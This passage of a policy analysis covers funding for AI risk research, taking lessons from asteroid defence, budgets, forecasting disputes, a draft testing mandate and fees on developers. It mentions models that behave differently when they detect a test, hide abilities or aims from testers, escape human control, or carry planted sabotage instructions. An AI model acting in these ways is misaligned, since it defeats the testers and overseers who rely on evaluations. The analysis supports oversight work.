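Private funding is hard to total because the available figures cover different things. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million on one round of grants for technical safety research in 2025. That is four times CAISI's yearly appropriation, and it excludes the donor's grants for AI policy. The OpenAI Foundation pledged far more, $25 billion, in October 2025, but the pledge covers medical research as well as protection against AI risks, and the foundation did not give a yearly amount for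 either.

Companies probably spend more on safety research than governments do, though they don't publish comparable totals. Any total would depend heavily on what counts as safety research, because some work, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, both protects the public and improves the product.

A company can also drop a commitment without notice. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team studying how to control AI more capable than people. It disbanded the team less than a year later.

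### How each body does on the test of sustained funding

| Body | Money | In the regular budget? | Through years without a disaster? | Under a government that wants to end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | $10 million a year, plus a loan | Yes, except the loan | Level for three years, before inflation | Kept its money but lost some independence |
| NSF's safety programme (US) | $20 million in total | No, two rounds of grants | No | Not tested |
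| AI Security Institute (UK) | £66 million a year | Yes | Too early to judge | Survived a friendly change of government |
| Safeguarded AI (UK) | £59 million in total | No, a programme with an end | Too early to judge | Not tested |
| AI Office (EU) | About €9 million for safety contracts | Staff yes, contracts no | Too early to judge | Not tested, but the law protects its duty |
| AI Safety Institute (Canada) | C$50 million over five years | For a fixed term | Too early to judge | Not tested |

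The middle test is difficult to apply to AI because these bodies, or in the case of ARIA and NSF their safety programmes, date from 2023 or later, and public interest in AI has been high throughout. Funding should have been easier to increase in these years, so CAISI's flat $10 million is a worse sign than the same figure would be for an asteroid survey.

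## Which methods could work for AI risk research, and which could not

CAISI's budget stayed at $10 million while public alarm about AI grew, so the severity of a risk evidently doesn't bring in money by itself. *Lessons for artificial intelligence from other global risks* (Baum, de Neufville and colleagues, 2022) drew the same lesson from biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids. According to a summary by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where three of the four authors worked, the chapter also found that efforts to reduce a global risk often succeed only with support from people who stand to lose from them. Fossil-fuel companies played down global warming, and AI companies could do the same with AI risk. Asteroids are the more hopeful case, because politicians learned to take them seriously even though people used to laugh at the subject.

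Comparisons with older dangers can help even where AI differs from them, though critics often object that it is too different. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that take lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and concluded that the differences can be useful. If a policy worked for one technology and would fail for another, it is worth knowing why.

### How AI differs from an asteroid

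The search for asteroids cut the estimated yearly chance of an extinction-level impact from about 1 in 200 million to less than 1 in 15 billion, according to Big Think, without moving any of them. A good test result for an AI model is weaker evidence than a well-measured orbit. Observing an asteroid doesn't change its orbit, but an AI company can train a model to pass the tests the company expects, and a model may behave differently if it detects a test. A good result also goes out of date when the developer changes the model or users connect it to new tools.

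NASA can observe asteroids without asking permission, and nobody earns money from them. But AI companies profit from the systems that researchers want to examine, and they employ many of the people who know how to examine them. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) points out that these companies can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using outside evaluators altogether.

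AI also changes much faster than asteroids do. Amy Mainzer proposed her asteroid telescope in 2011, and NASA plans to launch it in 2027. The asteroids will still be in nearly the same orbits, but large language models did not exist in 2011. AI risk researchers can't wait sixteen years for one big instrument. They mostly need funding for people who can keep developing new tests, which is the kind of spending that Congress has protected least.

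Both fields suffer from free riding. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, notes that the United States and Europe pay for nearly all of the world's asteroid defence, although everyone benefits. She expects the problem to be worse for AI, because if one country restricts its own companies, another may press ahead to gain the economic advantage. This is a stronger objection to restrictions than to research, because Americans are also safer if a foreign developer uses American safety research without paying for it.

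### What an estimate of AI risk can settle

The asteroid estimates persuaded officials partly because the search looked worthwhile across almost the whole range of plausible figures. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has tried to work out how much to spend on AI risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts with this rough formula:

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

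Here s is the share of national income (GDP) worth spending, δ is the chance that AI causes human extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones supposes that η is 0.01 and δ is 1%. He values a life at $10 million, which is about 180 years of consumption for an average American. Multiplying η, δ and V gives 0.018, so the country should spend nearly 1.8% of GDP, or about $500 billion a year.

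In his full model, he assumes more optimistically that spending could remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade.

These results depend on a value of δ that nobody knows. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that asteroids are an exception among extinction risks because scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts using known physics. AI has no comparable record or theory, so forecasters have to guess. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to change one another's minds. The table shows the participants' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 and the optimal spending for each estimate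 in Jones's full model, with his other assumptions unchanged.

| Group | Low estimate (25th percentile) | Median | High estimate (75th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25%: spend 0.6% of GDP | 3%: spend 27% | 12%: spend 41% |
| Experienced forecasters | Near zero: spend nothing | 0.38%: spend 5% | 1%: spend 16% |

The spending figures are too high, because the forecasts run to 2100 while Jones's model covers a risk within ten years. But a budget office could justify almost any decision with answers that range from nothing to two-fifths of national income.

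Checking the forecasters' past accuracy doesn't solve this. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is always right except that she never gives a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, showing that she was worse than a perfect forecaster would take around a hundred million forecasts. A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities make people accountable, because others can see who predicts AI progress well. That is a good reason to ask for forecasts of what models will be able to do next year, but it doesn't help much with forecasts of extinction.

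Chevalier tests Jones's figures against what governments spend on asteroids. She estimates that about $3 billion of American spending over a decade halved the danger to the country, which implies that the government valued each American life at only about $0.75 million, a tenth of Jones's benchmark. Her result is fragile because she counts a strike that destroys one American city as if it killed the whole population. NASA's 2003 team estimated the remaining risk at about 300 deaths a year worldwide, perhaps 15 of them American. Halving that risk for ten years would save 75 Americans at $40 million each, or 1,500 people worldwide at $2 million each. On these figures, the United States spends generously per American protected, but much less per person protected worldwide.

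A more useful estimate for AI would cover narrower harms that leave a record, such as break-ins by AI agents. It would also need a list of programmes with the cost and expected benefit of each, which NASA's team produced and AI researchers lack. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess catastrophic risks over the next 30 years, and RAND (2024) did so for AI, asteroids, pandemics and three other hazards. A similar law could also require an estimate of what it would cost to reduce these risks.

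### Private money and who takes over

Gifts led to lasting public funding when a government body could take over the same work, as NASA did with Spacewatch, or when governments joined a fund from the start, as they did with CEPI. AI risk research has generous donors but lacks a public body large enough to take over from them. CAISI couldn't take over even Coefficient Giving's 2025 grant round for technical safety research.

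Donors could instead pay for work that makes a public programme easier to start, such as the priced list or a trial of new tests on a few models. They could also pay for lobbying. When the B612 Foundation was trying to raise $450 million for its own telescope, Open Philanthropy's *Asteroid Detection* (2013) mentioned that philanthropists could lobby a government to build one. NASA is now building such a telescope, although it is unclear how much lobbying contributed.

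A matching agreement would give a stronger link than either. A donor could promise $10 million a year for university research if Congress adds the same amount to a named budget line. The donor's share should fall on a fixed schedule, because otherwise appropriators can rely on the donor's money indefinitely.

### Alarm has brought bills about powers

Outbreaks brought money quickly when the disease had reached the United States and there was something to buy. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a similar shock for AI. Within days, House members unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment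 on Capitol Hill*).

Most of the proposals would create powers or penalties. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bills to require independent audits, let victims of hacking by AI agents sue, make developers maintain an off switch, and ban AI more capable than people. Some would need publicly funded testers, but legislators can vote to require an off switch without appropriating money for it.

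The attack also left Congress with no large public costs to cover. In that respect it was more like the Chelyabinsk explosion than an outbreak. An AI incident that shut down hospitals might well bring emergency funding, but most of it would probably go to repairs.

The chance to pass ambitious measures may not last. Hatz describes how governments seriously discussed international control of nuclear technology for a few years after 1944, until the plans failed amid the early Cold War. AI researchers would need a plan ready before the next shock, and part of it should be funded through the regular budget, since the Ebola and Zika laws suggest that emergency funding is temporary.

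The ROOT CAUSE Act, a current bill, could help turn incidents into evidence. It would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board to find out why major incidents happened, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The board could not punish anyone, which might make companies more willing to talk to it.

### A Brown Act for AI models

The Brown Act worked as an oversight tool because anyone could compare the number of known asteroids with a target. The draft below applies the same idea to AI. It is an illustration, and nobody has proposed it in this form.

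> In each calendar year from 2029, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation shall ensure that independent testers examine at least 90% of covered models for every named hazard before release. By March 1 of the following year, the Center shall report the share examined to Congress and publish it.

The definitions would matter more than the percentage:

- **Covered model:** any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, or any that matches such a model on a set of standard tests. The Center would update both limits each year.
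- **Named hazards:** help with biological or chemical weapons, serious cyberattacks, escape from human control, and concealment of abilities or aims from testers.
- **Independent tester:** a person or organisation that the developer neither chose nor pays directly.
- **Release:** the first use outside a secure test, including use by the developer's own staff.

The closest real proposal is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on November 10, 2026. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for capabilities that could aid cyberattacks or the use or development of chemical, biological or radiological weapons.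 President Trump's executive order of June 2 had set up only a voluntary scheme and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

The Gottheimer bill would bind companies, while the draft target would measure whether a government testing office was doing its job. The two could work together, since the office can't reach 90% if developers can refuse testing.

The draft target does fairly well on the four design points, but each raises a problem that the asteroid survey didn't have:

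| Design point | In the draft | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Countable target | 90% of covered models, for every hazard | Only developers know about every model, so they must have to declare them |
| Deadline | Every year from 2029 | A model can go out of use before an auditor reads the report |
| Named agency | CAISI | Its staff now informally report to the White House |
| Expiry date | None for the duty | The list of hazards and the definition of a covered model still need regular updates |

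The account of the reporting arrangement comes from two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. CAISI had no permanent head in early November, and the government had recently renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A legal duty would be safer if the director served a fixed term and the White House could not delay the yearly report.

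### How to reach 90% and stay in danger

Suppose that developers release 20 covered models in a year and testers examine 18 of them for all four hazards. The government has met its target. But the two that nobody tested are the most capable, and together they account for half of the total danger. Suppose also that the tests find 60% of the dangerous capabilities in the other models, and that companies fix 70% of what the testers find. These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows how little a high score could mean:

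| Step | Share of the danger covered or removed |
|---|---|
| Share of models tested, the figure in the law | 90% |
| Tested models, weighted by how dangerous they are | 50% |
| Dangers that the tests find (50% × 60%) | 30% |
| Dangers that companies then fix (30% × 70%) | 21% |

Asteroid surveys are biased toward the most dangerous objects, because those are the easiest to find. AI testing has the opposite bias, because a developer can choose which model to leave untested and has the most to lose from a test of its best one.

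A company could also raise the score by releasing several harmless variants that pass easily, or by calling a new model an update. A testing office under pressure could replace a month of expert work with an afternoon of multiple-choice questions. Both the company and the office would be within the rules if the law counted only completed tests.

The law could fix some of this by requiring tests of each developer's most capable model, whatever the overall percentage. The yearly report could also list how long each test took, whether testers could use a version of the model without safety training, and what the company changed afterwards.

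The hardest number to obtain is the share of dangers that tests find. To estimate it, AI testers could adapt the method astronomers use to check how complete a catalogue is. One team would plant flaws in copies of a model, such as a hidden instruction to sabotage code, and another would look for them without knowing what they were. If the second team found 12 of 20 flaws, its detection rate would be 60%. Real dangers could be harder to find than planted ones, so this rate would be an upper estimate, but it would at least help identify tests that find almost nothing.

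The Brown Act's greatest weakness was that it provided no money, and this target would also be useless without funding. If each test costs $500,000, giving 20 models four tests each would cost $40 million a year, twice what the House bill for CAISI would authorize. Underfunding could do even more harm under the Gottheimer bill, which would let a company release its model if the government missed its review deadline. Congress could weaken that law by giving the reviewers too few staff.

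### Agencies that already want part of the work

Dreier found that the asteroid search received money when it helped NASA with something else the agency wanted. AI risk research meets this condition better than it meets any of the others, because several agencies already worry about hacking, weapons and competition with China. Baum (2015) notes in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* that many people care only about the near future or their own communities. They may still pay for work that protects the distant future if it also protects a power grid next year.

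The most obvious partner is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend federal networks and essential services. Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for it in fiscal 2027, nearly 270 times CAISI's regular budget. One House bill would have CISA help civilian agencies see which AI agents are on their networks, limit what those agents can access and shut them off if necessary. Another would let CISA test a program to bring in AI specialists from universities and companies. Methods for containing an agent are useful whether a foreign hacker has taken it over or it is pursuing its own aim.

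The same telescope images served both planetary defense and NASA's plans for astronaut missions, but a cybersecurity agency has little reason to study whether a future model could mislead its own developers for months. Researchers would need to choose projects that are clearly useful to the agency and also help answer their own question, and find other funding for the rest of their work.

Security agencies may also keep the results secret. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration was presenting model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. Asteroid observers could build on one another's work because they shared their data. An AI programme run entirely by the NSA might get more money than CAISI but leave university researchers no better informed. Agencies could address this by publishing their test methods and summary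 results while withholding details that would help an attacker.

### A promise to buy testing tools

BioShield promised to buy vaccines that had almost no other customers. AI companies already buy or build many testing tools, so a purchase guarantee makes sense only for tools they have little reason to want, such as a program that lets an outsider look for hidden aims in a model without the developer's help.

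Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the government promises $30 million for a tool that finds at least 80% of the planted flaws in models the tool's makers have never seen, and raises a false alarm on no more than 5% of clean ones. A small firm thinks the work would cost $8 million and has a 35% chance of success. Its expected profit is 0.35 × 30 − 8, or $2.5 million, so the project is worth trying.

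Vaccine makers rarely have to worry that the human body will change before they finish, but new kinds of AI model could make the tool useless before delivery. If the chance of that is 30%, the firm's expected result becomes 0.35 × 0.7 × $30 million − $8 million, a loss of about $0.65 million. If the government unconditionally pays $5 million of the price at the start, the firm can again expect a gain, now about $3.1 million. The contracts would therefore have to be short, with some money paid early, and the government would lose that money if the work failed.

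A finished tool would also need regular updates, as a stockpile needs new doses. The contract could include a yearly payment that continues only while the tool passes a test on a new set of planted flaws. This would avoid part of the stockpile's problem if Congress set aside money for the yearly payments along with the purchase price.

The government should be especially careful about who wins. A large AI company might build the best tool, but it would then be selling the government the tool for judging the company's own models. At the least, government staff would need to be able to run and inspect the tool without the company's help. Awarding several small contracts would also make the government less likely to depend on one supplier, as it did for the anthrax vaccine.

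### Who would defend the money

The programmes that survived recent cuts usually had a laboratory or contractor that needed them. The NEO Surveyor website at UCLA (2025) promotes an article warning that cuts would endanger the search for asteroids and the supply of trained scientists and engineers. Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi* finds that planetary defense has fared reasonably well under both parties, perhaps because its benefits are easy to see.

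AI was an important issue in the midterm elections, but voters who object to a data centre near their homes may not notice if a testing office loses half its staff. Specialists who lose those jobs can often find better-paid ones at AI companies, so they have less reason to lobby than an asteroid scientist whose only likely employer is NASA.

Congress's committee structure may also be an obstacle. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work from their committees. Such a panel could give AI research a small group of informed defenders. Without it, supporters will need a reliable ally on the subcommittee that sets CAISI's funding.

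Researchers could win more political defenders for AI risk funding by placing shared test centres at a few universities and national laboratories. Each centre would provide local jobs, equipment that a politician could visit, and results to report. Spreading small grants across all fifty states would probably do less, judging by the preparedness grants, because few recipients would depend on them. But a centre could use local influence to keep its funding after its work had stopped being useful, so Congress should make it compete for renewal every few years.

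Some of the strongest potential defenders are AI companies. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. This is encouraging because Baum and colleagues found that help from people with something to lose often matters. But a company gives up little by taking this position while taxpayers fund the work and testing is voluntary. A stronger test would be whether it still supported CAISI after CAISI found a serious danger and asked for a delay.

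### Should AI companies pay?

The case for charging companies is that they create the risk and earn money from it. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) argues that developers should have to show that their systems are safe, at release and for as long as people use them. If so, the cost of checking is an ordinary business expense. Drug companies already pay fees when the Food and Drug Administration reviews their products. In the first illustration above, a fee of $500,000 per test would raise the whole $40 million without using the money that CAISI and NASA compete for.

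There is some support in Congress for making AI companies pay for the costs they create. A House proposal would make data centres pay the full cost of their energy and infrastructure, and Senator Mark Warner wants to use revenue linked to AI data centres to retrain workers. Neither proposal would fund safety research, but both rest on the same principle.

The main objection to funding an office through fees is that it may avoid upsetting the companies that pay them. To guard against this, the law would fix the fee in advance, require the developer to pay it whether or not the model passed, and have the government choose the tester. Voluntary payments lack this protection because a company that dislikes the results can stop paying.

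Fees could also favour the largest companies, which can afford them more easily than new competitors can. Linking the fee to the computing power used in training would help. Funding tests is harder when a foreign developer publishes a powerful model for anyone to download, since nobody may be willing to pay. Public money would have to cover those tests, or the most widely available models could go untested.

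The case for public money is stronger for research that isn't tied to a particular product. A method for detecting deception would help every developer and everyone affected by AI, including people who never buy it, so no single company has enough reason to pay for developing the method. Companies also have little incentive to fund work that might show their whole approach to be unsafe. To be independent, a government also needs its own experts, and Gottheimer argues that outside testing firms lack the capacity and security clearances to replace them.

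Opponents can object that this subsidises some of the richest companies in the world by doing their safety work for them. That objection is strong when the research mainly makes a product more reliable, but much weaker when the results let the public check the companies' claims, because a company can't credibly check its own claims.

The government could reasonably charge companies for tests of their own models and use appropriations for shared research and permanent staff. Fees alone would not pay salaries reliably. If developers released 10 covered models one year instead of 20, the testing office in the illustration would lose $20 million in fees but would still need its experts to test the next one.
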